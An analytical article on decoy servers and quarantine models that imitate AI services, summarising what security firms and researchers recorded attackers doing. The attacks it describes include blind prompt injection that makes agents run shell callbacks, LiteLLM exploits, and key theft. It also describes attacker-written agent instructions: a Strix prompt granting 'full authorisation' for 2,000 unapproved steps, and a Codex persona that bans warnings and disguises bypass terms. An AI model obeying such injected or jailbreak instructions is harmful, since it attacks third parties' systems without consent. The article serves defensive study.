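# Honeypots and quarantine models for studying attacks on AI systems

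## What decoys and quarantine models are and how they are isolated

A honeypot, or decoy, is a computer system with no real function that a defender puts where attackers will find it, to record what they do to it. Defenders have used honeypots since at least the 1980s, usually as fake servers on a network. NIST, the US standards institute, also applies the word to single resources, such as a file placed on a server to attract intruders. Several companies and research groups now run honeypots that imitate language models, the servers that run them, and the software that connects them to tools and documents. A related technique is the quarantine model, a separate, disposable model that answers suspected attackers in place of the production model, which serves real users. The quarantine model has no access to real data or tools.

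Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) name two purposes for decoys in *SoK*, a survey of research on honeypots and language models. A decoy takes up time that attackers would otherwise spend on a real target, and it shows the defender how attackers work or just that somebody has already broken in.

### Interaction levels and clean evidence

Decoys differ in how much they let an attacker do, called the interaction level. A low-interaction decoy gives fixed replies, while a high-interaction one runs real vulnerable software. Deutsche Telekom, which maintains the T-Pot honeypot collection, compares a low-interaction decoy to a film set where the street looks real until someone steps through a door. A high-interaction decoy stays convincing much longer, but an attacker may take it over and use it to reach the defender's real network.

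For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) built a low and a medium version of a decoy that imitates Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own hardware. Neither version has a model behind it. The low version always shows the same list of models, even after a visitor asks to change it. The medium version keeps a record of each visitor until 30 minutes pass without a request, so its model list can change in response to what that visitor does. It answers common test prompts using a dictionary and a few pattern rules, which let it repeat a word when asked and give the right result for a simple sum. It also waits 52 to 54 seconds when a visitor prompts a model that is supposedly not yet loaded, because a real server needs time to load a large model into memory.

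Four copies ran for 84 days in the summer of 2026 and recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 network addresses. The more realistic medium version drew only slightly more addresses than the low version (1,859 compared with 1,799), and visitors returned to it slightly more often. Most of the traffic was automated discovery, for which a fixed reply is enough.

Even a crude decoy is useful because nobody has a legitimate reason to send it requests, so the defender rarely has to separate attacks from honest use. This is much harder on a live service. Suppose the service receives a million requests, 100 of them attacks, and a filter catches all 100 but also flags 1% of the honest requests. The defender then has to find the 100 attacks among about 10,000 false alarms. These figures are invented, but false alarms usually outnumber real detections when attacks are rare.

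Not all honeypot traffic is adversarial, although IEEE's *Honey Pot (computing)* defines it that way. Researchers who count exposed AI servers have to contact them, and some of those servers are decoys. It is therefore safer to call the traffic "unsolicited." Whether a visitor meant harm has to be judged from the trace, the full record of that visitor's interaction with the decoy.

### The parts of an AI service and their fakes

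An ordinary request to an AI service starts at an inference endpoint, a network address that accepts prompts and returns a model's output. In many companies it passes through an AI gateway, software such as LiteLLM that forwards requests to several model providers and holds the keys for all of them. The model may then draw on documents from a store (retrieval), notes saved from earlier sessions (memory), and outside tools, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data. A defender can set up a fake version of any of these components, all of which attackers can target.

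Attackers target model endpoints to get free computing. Using someone else's model access or computing power without permission is called LLMjacking, and Zenity's *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You*, a post by a security vendor that runs a network of AI decoys, reports attackers doing this. Attackers target gateways for the keys stored there. Zenity also saw attempts to exploit flaws in LiteLLM, a gateway, sometimes within a day of the flaws' publication. A fake gateway can hold canaries, which are planted items whose use shows that someone has reached or copied them. Cobalt's *Building Honey-AI, Part 1*, by a security-testing company, describes a decoy that records every fake key it hands out. If one of those keys appears in a later request, the defender knows that someone took it and tried to use it, which is much stronger evidence than a page view.

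Attackers target the model itself with jailbreaks (prompts or conversations designed to make a model answer requests it was trained to refuse), attempts to read its hidden instructions, and model extraction (collecting a model's answers to train a copy). The decoy for these attacks is another model or a script that produces plausible answers.

Cobalt's decoy includes an MCP server that poses as a company's internal one and offers functions for reading files, querying a database or fetching secrets. A decoy like this can return invented results without running anything. Operators can also infer a client's purpose from how it uses the tools. A client that only lists them may be exploring, while one that calls the function for fetching secrets is fairly clearly trying to obtain them. A fake retrieval store similarly returns synthetic documents as search results, and a fake memory holds invented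 notes.

Tools and stores also matter because of prompt injection, which is text placed where a model will read it to make the model follow an attacker's instructions. Agents tend to trust a tool's output, so Cobalt considers an injection hidden in a tool result more interesting than one typed into a chat. A decoy with only a chat window would never receive an injection through a tool result. Cobalt's post describes a design that defenders can imitate, but it leaves the results to a sequel and so provides hardly any evidence of what attackers do.

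### Two placements

A standalone decoy is placed on the open internet for attackers to find. Examples include Elzer and colleagues' Ollure and Zenity's sensors. Zenity spreads its sensors across several cloud providers and regions to distinguish internet-wide scanning from activity aimed at a particular target. Standalone decoys are good at catching people and programs that look for any exposed server, but they provide almost no information about someone targeting one company's chatbot.

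A quarantine model covers this second case, because its traffic comes from the live service. In *HoneyRoute*, Jin (2026) proposes a router that scores each request and sends suspicious ones to a disposable model. The idea is older than language models. In *Detecting Targeted Attacks Using Shadow Honeypots*, Anagnostakis, Sidiroglou and colleagues (2005) sent traffic that a detector had flagged as unusual to an instrumented copy of the protected software, partly to check whether the detector was right.

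The best recent measurements of diversion concern web applications rather than models. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) put a router in front of 40 vulnerable applications and prepared an isolated copy of each, called the shadow. Once a client touched a planted lure, or sent an attack pattern to a part of the application marked in advance as risky, the router sent all that client's later requests to the shadow. They tested this against ARTEX, an automated framework that criminals and spies have used in real intrusions. ARTEX compromised 20 of the 40 applications without the router and none with it, although nine of the 40 runs with the router were invalid. In 14 cases, its attack succeeded on the shadow instead. A second attacker, the model Claude Opus 4.8 working as an agent, still compromised 5 of the 40 applications with the router in place. The study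 has one run per application and doesn't compare diversion with simply blocking the same clients, so it shows that diversion can work but not whether it works better than blocking.

Diversion has drawbacks that a standalone decoy avoids. Requests reach the real service until the router confirms that the client is an attacker, and ARTEX made a median of six before that point. An attacker who changes address or account is treated as unknown again. The shadow's log is also no longer clean evidence of an attack, because everything in it depends on the detector's judgement. In 117 runs the router never confirmed the harmless crawler that Roh and colleagues used as a control, but that crawler only followed links and did not log in, search or upload anything. An honest user confirmed by mistake would have stayed on the fake application, because the router never moves a client back. With a quarantine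 model, the same mistake would give a paying customer answers from the wrong model without their knowledge.

Agent designers use a similar term, "quarantined LLM", for a working part of an honest user's assistant, and the two are easily confused. In the dual-LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, the quarantined LLM reads untrusted text and has no tools, while a privileged model has the tools and never receives that text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a quarantined model that finds an email address in a document and stores it under a variable name. The privileged model can pass the variable along but cannot read its contents, so instructions hidden in the document never reach the model that could act on them. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) names two systems with this split built in, CaMeL and FIDES. The split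 alone does not stop every leak. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) includes a case in which an injection makes the quarantined model copy notes into a reply, which the agent then sends.

The quarantined LLM works for the user and is supposed to answer correctly, with no deception involved. A quarantine model instead responds to a suspected attacker and may give false answers, and the defender uses it to collect the trace.

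### One request through a contained decoy

*Know Your Enemy*, a paper by the nonprofit research group Honeynet Project, gives containing the attacker's activity priority over recording it whenever the two conflict. The O'Reilly online edition of Lance Spitzner's 2002 book *Honeypots* calls for at least two layers of containment, in case one fails, and for both manual and automatic control. These rules predate AI services by two decades but apply to them with little change.

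A stranger who finds a decoy inference endpoint might send it a prompt telling it to open the server's configuration file with the shell tool, then download a program from an outside address and run it.

The request arrives in a cloud account that the defender opened only for the decoy, on a network with no route to the company's network. An attacker who takes over the whole machine, including administrator rights, therefore controls only the decoy. Small oversights can still reveal that it is a decoy. Roh and colleagues gave each shadow its own network, storage and fake secret, but its software containers had different names from those of the real application, and in seven runs an attacker able to run code could see those names.

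Before any system answers a request, a separate process copies the request to a log outside the decoy. The decoy can add entries to this log but isn't permitted to change or delete them. Otherwise, an attacker who controlled the decoy could alter or erase evidence of the attack.

The configuration file in the decoy's reply is fake, and the key inside it is a canary. The machine should hold no real credentials, with one easily missed exception. A decoy that uses a commercial model needs a working key for that model. The defender can keep this key on a proxy outside the decoy and cap the spending, or run a small open model locally instead. The cap matters because, in one of the studies that Bridges and colleagues survey, ordinary honeypot traffic exceeded the model provider's rate limits.

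The decoy could harm others at the download step, so the defender restricts its egress, the network traffic that leaves it. Roh and colleagues built a strict version of this to hold ARTEX in their laboratory, and a decoy can use the same arrangement. Traffic could leave only through a proxy, which permitted only the address of ARTEX's model provider. A helper program sent all other outgoing traffic to a dead end and logged it. Before each series of runs, the researchers checked that the permitted address answered only through the proxy, that ARTEX could reach its target but not outside hosts, and that blocked attempts appeared in the log. An alert attacker can tell from the failed download that something is odd, and no design fully removes this conflict between containing the decoy and keeping it convincing.

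Network rules do not restrict what a model says in its replies. If a decoy offers a capable model, its answers can guide an attack elsewhere even if the decoy never opens a connection. Zenity watched attackers connect autonomous hacking agents to model servers they had hijacked, in one case to target a live website. Ollure avoids this problem because it has no model, but a quarantine model needs limits on what it will help with.

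Finally, the defender destroys the machine, its network and its disk, keeping only the log, and builds a new machine from a clean image. Otherwise, anything one visitor left behind would make the next trace harder to interpret. Roh and colleagues saw a similar problem on the attacker's side, where ARTEX kept a database across tasks and drew on records from other tasks in 147 of 176 recorded runs. They could not tell whether those records helped or misled it.

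The decoy control in NIST's security catalogue, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SC-26 Mappings*, requires isolation measures and adds that some uses may need a lawyer's advice before deployment.

### The common architecture and the old giveaways

Bridges and colleagues reviewed work up to October 2025 on decoys that use a language model to write their replies. Most of these decoys imitate a command line rather than an AI service, so the review applies to AI-service decoys by analogy. The designs had converged on one layout. A server facing the attacker imitates the network service. Behind it, a filter answers scanners and familiar commands with stored or scripted replies and passes only unfamiliar input to the model. Another component builds the model's prompt from the command, a record of supposed changes to the simulated machine, and a shortened session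 history. The model writes the reply, and a data store keeps everything.

The filter limits how much an attacker can flood the model or run up its bill, and it screens out some prompt injections aimed at the decoy. It also suits the traffic, since 99.2% of activity in one three-week deployment was simple scanning. In the sessions that went further, the best model raised the average length from 2.96 commands to 5.83.

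The survey gives little support for Deutsche Telekom's 2025 claim that models like these eliminate the effort and risk of traditional high-interaction decoys. In one experiment it covers, five graduate students judged more than 1,400 command-line replies from GPT-3.5 and found only 52% convincing, though newer models would presumably do better. A more serious problem is that old ways of recognising honeypots often still work, and better text does nothing to prevent some of them.

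| What gives a decoy away | Example | What a language model cannot repair |
|---|---|---|
| Contents and setup | Default welcome messages and file listings | Open ports and low-level network signatures |
| Output and behaviour | Odd delays; a live display that never updates | Real-time behaviour |
| Missing functions | A download that reports success although no traffic left the machine | Actual traffic, files and running programs |
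| Several signs together | Classifiers trained on timing, services and protocols | The added confidence from combining signs |

Default settings are the easiest of these to exploit. One group in the survey used 20 signatures for the standard replies of open-source honeypots to find more than 19,000 of these honeypots online. Timing works differently for AI decoys. A fake command line that uses a model to generate replies tends to answer too slowly, whereas Ollure, which has no model, answered too fast and needed artificial delays.

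Bridges and colleagues conclude that model-driven decoys are particularly suited to autonomous agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out the attack, because scripted bots do not need the realism and skilled humans see through it. The results of Roh and colleagues are mixed on this point. ARTEX reported a planted fake secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs, and in five of those runs, its report called some other item a decoy. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a fake secret in 80 runs against the same kind of lures.

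## Fake AI servers run by GreyNoise and Wiz

GreyNoise, a company that sells data about internet scanning, ran fake Ollama servers from October 2025 to January 2026 and recorded 91,403 sessions. Wiz, which sells security software for cloud systems, ran a wider range of decoys for 90 days and published the results in August 2026 as *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*. GreyNoise mostly saw automated searches for usable servers, while Wiz also saw what attackers did after breaking in.

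### Requests that made servers call out

One campaign against GreyNoise's decoys used server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a server send a request to an address the attacker chooses. Ollama downloads a model when a client gives it the model's name or a web address. An attacker can give it an address that nobody else knows and wait to see whether a request, known as a callback, arrives there. Because the attacker uses a different address for each target, a callback shows which server is vulnerable.

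The attackers used a testing service from ProjectDiscovery, a maker of security tools, to detect callbacks. GreyNoise saw them try the same trick on software connected to Twilio, a text-messaging service, by changing the address the software fetches pictures from. Traffic peaked over Christmas, with 1,688 sessions in 48 hours. The 62 source addresses were in 27 countries, but 99% of the attacks had the same technical fingerprint, probably because they came from Nuclei, a free vulnerability scanner. Anyone can run Nuclei, so the fingerprint does not show that a single group was responsible.

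GreyNoise concluded that the visitors were probably researchers or bug bounty hunters (people who report flaws for a reward), some of whom perhaps went further than they should have. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* reports a later sighting on Zenity's own decoys, which received a few dozen requests from three addresses between 24 March and 11 April 2026. Zenity suspected a malicious search for vulnerable servers, mainly because a reputation service had flagged the addresses. However, one address was an exit point for Tor, an anonymity network that many unrelated people share, so its bad reputation may have come from other users.

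University researchers also saw the technique. In the summer of 2026, Elzer and colleagues recorded 31 download and upload requests containing outside addresses, most in the format Zenity had described.

A callback by itself does little damage, but the attacker learns from it which servers to attack further. Zenity Labs explains that the attacker could next make the server download a malicious model, or use the error messages from failed downloads to find machines on the server's private network. Elzer and colleagues saw a few attempts at both. Ten download requests pointed to internal addresses, and three to an unknown outside source of models. Their decoy, Ollure, could not carry out any of these requests, so they never learned what the attackers would have done next.

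### Harmless questions to find usable models

On 28 December 2025, two IP addresses began requesting models by name from GreyNoise's servers. Over eleven days they tried at least 73 model endpoints, including those for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek models, and produced 80,469 sessions. GreyNoise thinks the people behind them were looking for misconfigured gateways that would let them use paid services for free.

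The prompts were short and harmless, so they were unlikely to set off an alarm. The visitors sent "hi" 32,716 times and asked how many states there are in the United States 27,778 times. A longer version, sent 17,979 times, also asked for the date and the model's identity. In IT Brew's *Cyberattackers taking inventory of exposed LLMs* (2026), Bob Rudis of GreyNoise explains that early models in particular had trouble with the question about states, so even a wrong answer helps to tell one model from another. He adds that brokers who sell access to models would value a list of reachable ones.

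Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, reports finding the same question many times in his own decoy logs. Stevens, an incident handler for the security training organisation SANS, thinks the visitors wanted to use open models, not necessarily exploit them. GreyNoise attributes the questions to a "professional threat actor" compiling a list of targets, because the two addresses that sent them had already been used to exploit more than 200 software flaws. This history is a good reason for suspicion, but different people can use one address at different times, and the visitors only asked questions during this campaign. *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems* nevertheless presents the findings as confirmation that a threat actor was targeting AI systems.

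### Traffic, visitors and attacks

Of the 91,403 sessions, 88% came from the two addresses that sent harmless questions. GreyNoise still calls all of them "attack sessions", and Hackread's headline, *Hackers Launch Over 91,000 Attacks on AI Systems Using Fake Ollama Servers*, calls them attacks. It is also unclear what counts as one session. GreyNoise lists five common prompts whose counts add up to 88,570, which is more than the number of sessions from those two addresses. Either some sessions contained several prompts, or the list includes prompts from other visitors.

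Zenity Labs provides a later comparison, with data from 22 February to 3 June 2026. Its decoys imitated Ollama, LiteLLM, LangServe (software for putting language-model applications online) and OpenClaw (an AI agent program). About 60,000 requests, from 235 addresses, only tested whether a server was answering or which version it ran. Another 31,000 requests asked for the list of available models, and these came from far more addresses, about 1,000. Only 446 prompts, from 57 addresses, asked a model to identify itself.

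Two automated visitors together made about 44,000 requests. One sent "Hi" to each of eight models 2,619 times, and the other sent "hello" to 31 models, about 23,000 times in total, while trying 40 different keys. Similarly, in the study by Elzer and colleagues, a single address sent 63,690 requests to one of the low-interaction decoys, more than a fifth of all the traffic in the study, although the typical address sent only two or three.

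Zenity Labs' data confirm that automated searches for AI servers continued after GreyNoise's study ended. The data give weaker support to Zenity's view that the volume suggests a malicious campaign, because a script can send thousands of requests even if its owner means no harm. Reputation services had flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses, which is better evidence, but a service may flag an address just for scanning. Zenity acknowledges that researchers and bug bounty hunters often use the same techniques.

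### Attacks on LiteLLM's MCP functions

Wiz's decoys imitated or ran AI software, including LiteLLM, Ollama, and agent-building tools such as Flowise, LangChain and Langflow. LiteLLM can connect to both model providers and MCP servers, and Wiz saw attackers exploit two flaws in its MCP functions.

One flaw made LiteLLM accept invalid logins. When it failed to validate a login token, it created a user record with no restrictions instead of refusing the request. Visitors tested this with one-character tokens. Wiz's researchers had discovered the flaw earlier in the year. In the example that Wiz prints, the visitor requests only a list of models, so it shows someone trying the login flaw but not using an MCP tool.

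The other flaw let attackers run commands. LiteLLM lets a user test the settings for an MCP server before saving them, and the test runs whatever command the settings contain. The attackers submitted settings for a fake MCP server whose command was a short Python script. The script downloaded a cryptocurrency miner, started it, and deleted the downloaded files, which does not stop a miner that is already running. It then sent the reply a genuine MCP server would give, so the connection test appeared to succeed. The attackers also had the script put the output of their commands in the description of an invented MCP tool, where they could read it.

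Microsoft (2026), which also sells security products, investigated a real LiteLLM gateway that had been compromised and concluded that the attacker had probably used the flaw in the connection test. The attacker also installed mining software, copied keys from the gateway's database and set up a way to keep access to the machine. Wiz's decoys therefore attracted a kind of attack that organisations face, although neither company gives a figure for how often it happens.

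### Blind prompt injection

In a blind prompt injection, the attacker cannot see what the target agent does and needs an outside signal to tell whether it followed the instructions. Wiz reports such attacks on LangChain, Flowise, OpenWebUI (a chat interface for language models) and Node-RED (a tool for building automated workflows).

The attacker sends text telling an agent to use its shell tool, which runs commands on the machine, to contact an internet name invented for that target. The machine must first ask the Domain Name System (DNS) for the name's address. This lookup eventually reaches a server that records it, so the attacker learns that the agent ran the command. This works even if the agent's visible reply shows no sign of the command or a firewall blocks the connection that follows.

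Each invented name contained an internet address and a random string that identified the session. Wiz describes the address as the attacker's, but its example uses the victim's, which would be more useful for telling targets apart. After a callback, the attackers fetched further commands from Pastebin, a public site for sharing text. This kept the commands out of the application's logs and let the attackers change them later. Successful sessions ended with the attackers installing mining software.

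Wiz did not capture any of the prompts, but reconstructed a likely one from the processes that ran on the decoys and from published examples of prompt injection. There is therefore stronger evidence that commands ran and made callbacks than that a language model was instructed to run them. An attacker who exploited an ordinary software flaw to run the same commands might leave similar records. Node-RED, for example, can run commands without a language model. Wiz doesn't explain how it ruled out this kind of attack. Recording the full text of every prompt and tool call, and storing it outside the decoy, would settle the question in future deployments.

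### Attempts to steal keys from memory

LiteLLM's master key gives access to the whole gateway. In Wiz's decoys the key was not in a file on disk, so attackers ran a command to print it from variables in LiteLLM's Python code. They also looked for LiteLLM's configuration files in the usual places. Whoever wrote the commands clearly knew how LiteLLM works.

Wiz describes the command as extracting the key from the running gateway's memory. However, the command it published starts a new Python process, which has its own memory and cannot read the gateway's variables. The command would find the key only if LiteLLM loaded it again in the new process. The command is good evidence that the attackers were looking for the key, but it does not show that they obtained it.

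In the compromise that Microsoft investigated, the attacker used a more dependable method. The malicious program read the gateway's environment, the settings an operating system gives a program when it starts. It searched these settings for model providers' keys, the master key and the database login, then used that login to copy more keys. A realistic decoy should therefore have canaries in its environment and database as well as in its configuration files.

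Attackers also tried to identify the models behind Wiz's decoys. When a LiteLLM decoy still had its default master key, they used the key only to ask the model for its name. Wiz thinks the answer helped them decide whether to steal the provider's key, use the model for free or leave. This question was more direct than those GreyNoise recorded, and its use suggests how a search for reachable models can lead to LLMjacking.

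One attacker hid a mining program on a Langflow decoy in a folder with the same name as the settings folder for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. An administrator would have little reason to suspect that folder on a machine with AI tools.

Wiz gives no count of sessions, addresses or successful attacks, and its post ends with a list of its products that detect these techniques. Its examples are useful evidence of how attackers work, but not of how common each technique is or whether its use is increasing.

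### Akamai's captured mining program

Akamai, which also sells security services, published a detailed analysis of malware from an attack on its own Ollama decoy. The attacker's request to create a model included an instruction to download and run an installation script. Another request put the command in the template for a custom model.

The script tried three ways of downloading a program, in case the machine lacked the software for one of them, and stored the program in memory so that it never reached the disk. The program mined the cryptocurrency Monero but used at most half of the processor's capacity, to avoid attention. It also let the attacker run commands on the machine, and if something stopped it, it restarted within 15 minutes. It communicated directly with other machines running the same software, so defenders had no central server to block.

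Akamai gives no traffic figures and does not identify a flaw that would make a real Ollama server run the script. Elzer and colleagues also found mining scripts in requests to create models, on a decoy that could not run them. Attackers evidently try this method, but neither source shows that it works on a real server.

### What each interaction level can show

GreyNoise's summary does not describe how realistic its servers' replies were. Almost everything it reports comes from the requests the servers received, so a low-interaction decoy could have collected the same evidence. However, a decoy with fixed replies cannot show what a visitor would do with a working server.

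A medium-interaction decoy can take the visitor a few steps further. On the two cloud copies of Ollure, the medium version received 3,593 requests to download models and the low version only 144, possibly because the medium version kept a changing list of models, so downloads appeared to work. But the requests came from 32 addresses on the medium version and 29 on the low, and the two copies on a university network received only 60 and 35 requests, so a few persistent scripts could explain the large difference in the cloud.

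Elzer and colleagues also saw visitors offer the supposed model tools for reading and writing files. Ollure had no model that could call those tools, so the visitors could not get any further. The researchers did not see anyone try to move from the decoy to another machine, but Ollure's design left no way to do this, so the data cannot be used to estimate how often attackers do it on real networks.

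Wiz needed decoys that ran at least some commands so it could see which program started another, where attackers looked for keys and how they hid their software. A decoy with a working agent can record more. Sekoia, another security company, ran a Flowise decoy on which an attacker stole credentials and then tried to use the AI agent to help plan attacks. But a realistic decoy still needs logging at every point where an attacker might give it instructions, as the missing prompts in Wiz's study show.

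### Callbacks and containment

Zenity describes having to find a middle ground between a decoy that attackers could use against others and one too rigid to fool anyone. Callbacks make this harder because an attacker can test the decoy with a single request.

Suppose an attacker tells a fake Ollama server to download a model from a unique address. If the defender blocks outgoing traffic but the server reports that the download succeeded, the attacker sees that no request arrived and knows the server is fake. If the server reports an error instead, the attacker may take it for a real server behind a strict firewall, but has little reason to return. If the defender allows all outgoing traffic, the request arrives, but an attacker could also use the fake server to send requests to other people's systems.

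Blocking callbacks may also hide the most serious attacks. Microsoft investigated a compromise of RAGFlow, a retrieval program, in which the server called back several days before the attacker ran code. If attackers return only to servers that have called back, a decoy with no outgoing traffic will record many searches and few break-ins. The defender could wrongly conclude that few attackers go beyond searching.

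Defenders have several partial solutions. One is a sinkhole, a server they control that receives traffic meant for somewhere else. Another is a simulated callback, in which a separate program reads the address in the attacker's request and sends a simple message to that address, without running anything the attacker supplied.

| Method | Does the callback reach the attacker? | Remaining risk to others |
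|---|---|---|
| Block new outgoing connections | No | Very little |
| Limit the number or speed of connections | Yes, within the limit | Attacks that need little traffic |
| Redirect connections to a sinkhole | No, but software on the decoy gets a reply | Little, if the redirection covers all traffic |
| Rewrite dangerous traffic | Usually | Attacks that the filter does not recognise |
| Simulate the callback | Yes | Requests to addresses chosen by the attacker |

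Rate limits work better for callbacks than for most other tests, because the attacker needs only one connection. *NoSEBrEaK*, a paper about attacks on early honeypot networks, mentions a limit of 15 outgoing connections a day, which an attacker could detect by opening connections until they began to fail. *Enabling an Anatomic View to Investigate Honeypot Systems* (2017) suggests blocking all outgoing connections when studying automated attacks and allowing perhaps 5 to 10 an hour when studying human attackers. This advice is harder to apply to blind injection, because an automated attack may also wait for a callback before it continues.

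Operators can also limit speed. *Characterising attacks targeting low-cost routers* (2020) restricted all traffic to and from its high-interaction decoys to 1 megabit per second. This makes a decoy much less useful for flooding another system, but a DNS lookup or an attack that fits in one short request still gets through. *A Survey on Honeypot Software and Data Analysis* (2016) adds that frequent resets and limits on outgoing traffic might reduce the operator's legal liability, because they show an effort to prevent harm.

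Attackers can sometimes detect redirection and rewriting. A sinkhole can imitate the internet for a malicious program, but it cannot add an entry to the attacker's own log, and the missing entry can reveal the redirection. According to the 2017 survey, some advanced attackers can also detect the redirection software. Early honeypot networks rewrote dangerous parts of outgoing messages to make attacks fail. *NoSEBrEaK* points out that an attacker could detect this by sending a known message to a second machine and checking whether it arrived unchanged.

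Simulated callbacks look promising for the attacks described here, since the attacker expects only a lookup or a short web request. The defender should send them only to known testing services. Otherwise an attacker could enter a victim's address on many decoys and make them all contact it. Callbacks can also carry stolen data. In the LiteLLM case, Microsoft saw the attacker send database records to a callback address in small pieces. A simulated callback should therefore repeat only the name or address that the attacker supplied.

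The operators disclose little about which of these methods they used. In its summary, GreyNoise recommends that owners of real servers block callbacks, but does not say whether its decoys did. Akamai gives no containment details, and Zenity discusses the balance it wants but not how it achieves it. Elzer and colleagues are more specific about Ollure, which imitates a download and the time it would take but makes no outgoing connections of its own. A visitor waiting for a callback would therefore never receive one.

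*InferD* (2026), a design for decoys that imitate AI servers, uses a similar approach and enforces it outside the decoy software. All the imitation servers run under one user account on the host machine. The operating system lets that account reply to visitors and communicate within the machine but blocks any new connection to the outside, so a bug in an imitation server cannot turn it into a relay for attacks. The rule is needed because containers, the isolated packages in which such software often runs, have unrestricted outgoing access by default and can bypass higher-level firewall settings.

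Wiz's decoys apparently allowed at least some outgoing traffic, since attackers fetched commands from Pastebin and installed mining software. Wiz advises blocking outgoing connections where possible but does not describe how it prevented attackers from using its own decoys against others. None of these operators reports using simulated callbacks, so it remains unknown whether attackers who receive one would reveal more.

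## Whole agent sessions captured by Zenity and a SANS contributor

In March 2026, three visitors tried to use the models that Zenity Labs' decoys appeared to expose, and each sent the instructions or tools of an AI agent. In August, a contributor to the Internet Storm Center, the threat-monitoring service of SANS, reported that his own decoy had received a working session from a programming agent. The agent's user was probably not attacking anyone.

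### Why one request can reveal a whole agent

An agent's language model can act only through a client, a program on the user's machine that sends the model a prompt and a list of tools. The model may reply with a tool call, a structured instruction to run one of those tools. The client runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends another request. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a paper about services that relay requests to model providers, points out that if someone alters a tool call on its way to the client, the agent runs the altered version.

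The interfaces that Zenity Labs imitated keep no memory between calls, so the client resends the agent's instructions, the conversation so far and the definitions of all its tools with each request. If a client switches to a decoy at its tenth request, the decoy also receives the nine earlier exchanges that another server handled. Encryption does not prevent this, because the encrypted connection ends at the decoy.

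Visitors typically send a short greeting to check that the endpoint answers, then send the full request. A decoy that passes this check can record an agent's instructions and tool descriptions almost at once, whereas an attacker at a fake command line reveals a plan one command at a time. But the tools run on the client's side, and the decoy receives only the results that the client reports, so it cannot confirm what the agent did to anyone else.

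### Three visitors to Zenity's decoys

Zenity Labs (2026) published the three cases in July. On 20 March, a visitor sent a fake Ollama server a 140,000-character prompt containing the full instructions for Strix, a well-known AI agent for penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses, normally with the owner's consent). The instructions told the agent that it had full authorisation and should work through at least 2,000 steps without asking permission, keeping its name out of the requests it sent. The conversation then directed it at an established French auction site and repeatedly told it to try again.

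All of this was in the captured requests. Zenity Labs inferred from the retries that a person might have been steering the attack as it happened. However, client software can repeat a failed request automatically, and Zenity Labs does not say whether the decoy gave useful answers. The aggressive wording is weaker evidence of intent than it looks, because it apparently comes from Strix's standard instructions, which every user of the program would send. The choice of target is stronger evidence, because a hired tester would have little reason to send details of a customer's weaknesses through a stranger's server. An unauthorised attack is therefore the more likely explanation.

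Zenity Labs says its sensors blocked the attempt before the visitor could complete it. *Proof Over Prediction*, Zenity's overview of the same research, goes further and describes attackers using exposed endpoints to attack other people's sites. It also describes Strix as running on the hijacked infrastructure, although the visitor wanted only a model from the decoy and ran the client elsewhere. Neither account gives evidence that the agent reached the auction site.

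A day earlier, another visitor had listed the models on a fake Ollama server and then used a desktop chat program to send it the definitions of 150 tools. Every tool's name began with a label for HexStrike AI, a free MCP server that lets an agent run existing hacking programs. Some of the tools scan networks, guess passwords or attack cloud accounts, and others create files or run any Python code. The request included no target, so Zenity Labs concluded that the visitor was setting up and testing the combination.

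Zenity Labs cites earlier reports of attackers using HexStrike, but the toolset comes with Kali Linux, an operating system popular with professional testers, so having it is weak evidence of malicious intent. Using a stranger's server without permission is better evidence of misconduct, if the visitor knew whose server it was.

Also on 19 March, a visitor connected Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to a fake LiteLLM gateway on which Zenity Labs had deliberately left a default key. Over 18 requests, the visitor typed only test messages such as a greeting, but replaced Codex's usual instructions with ones that told the model to act as a senior auditor with the highest legal authority. The new instructions forbade warnings about reverse engineering (working out how software works without its source code) and substituted technical terms for suspicious ones such as "login bypass". A note in Chinese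 at the start presented the work as an emergency in a hacking competition.

Zenity Labs checked this case more thoroughly than the others. The request headers named Codex, but any program can send false headers, so the researchers ran Codex against their own servers and compared the requests. The fields, roles and pattern of turns matched, which is good evidence that the visitor used Codex or a close copy of it. The comparison cannot show who the visitor was or what they wanted. Zenity Labs thinks the persona was written for reverse-engineering websites, because it told the model to find the signature parameters in recorded web traffic. Programmers who scrape websites also do this, and the visitor never gave the model such a task.

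One header contained a GitHub handle and the name of a repository for front-end work, the visible part of a website. Zenity Labs traced the handle to an anonymous account whose owner it considers the likely operator. It withheld the handle but published the internet addresses of all three visitors. It says reputation services had not flagged these addresses, and it treats this as a reason for closer scrutiny. But it had treated flagged addresses as a sign of malice when it reported the callbacks from Ollama servers, and reputation is not evidence if either result counts against a visitor.

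Other companies have since recorded similar activity. On 12 June 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig saw an attacker use exposed models to direct an automated hacking tool. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* describes the clearest case, in which a decoy run by the security company Symantec captured an agent's full instructions and about 74 tools. The agent could take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. Some of its tools were for stealing databases and managing networks of hijacked machines, and its instructions disguised credential theft as ordinary development work. A professional tester would have no use for some of these functions, so the intent is much less doubtful than with HexStrike or Codex.

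### A coding session meant for another service

The SANS diary appeared on 31 August 2026, and Ullrich (2026) discussed it the next day on the organisation's daily podcast, in *SANS Stormcast Tuesday, September 1st, 2026*. The contributor, whom Ullrich calls Renato, had set up a decoy that imitated Ollama and offered a few unremarkable local models. After scanners found it, clients began to request models it did not offer. Ullrich concludes that someone had "apparently" found the endpoint and advertised it to customers as a much better model, such as Anthropic's latest Opus.

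OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap*, a short summary of the diary, adds that the decoy received a genuine coding session, including its history, file-system output, the user's working directories and a list of local tools. Security Arsenal's *Malicious 'Free' LLM Endpoints Are Harvesting Coding-Agent Sessions* (2026), a longer account by a security vendor, describes the file-system output as a listing of files and says that directories of free services had listed the decoy under popular model names. Its warnings about source code and passwords concern what agents send in general, and neither account says that this session contained any.

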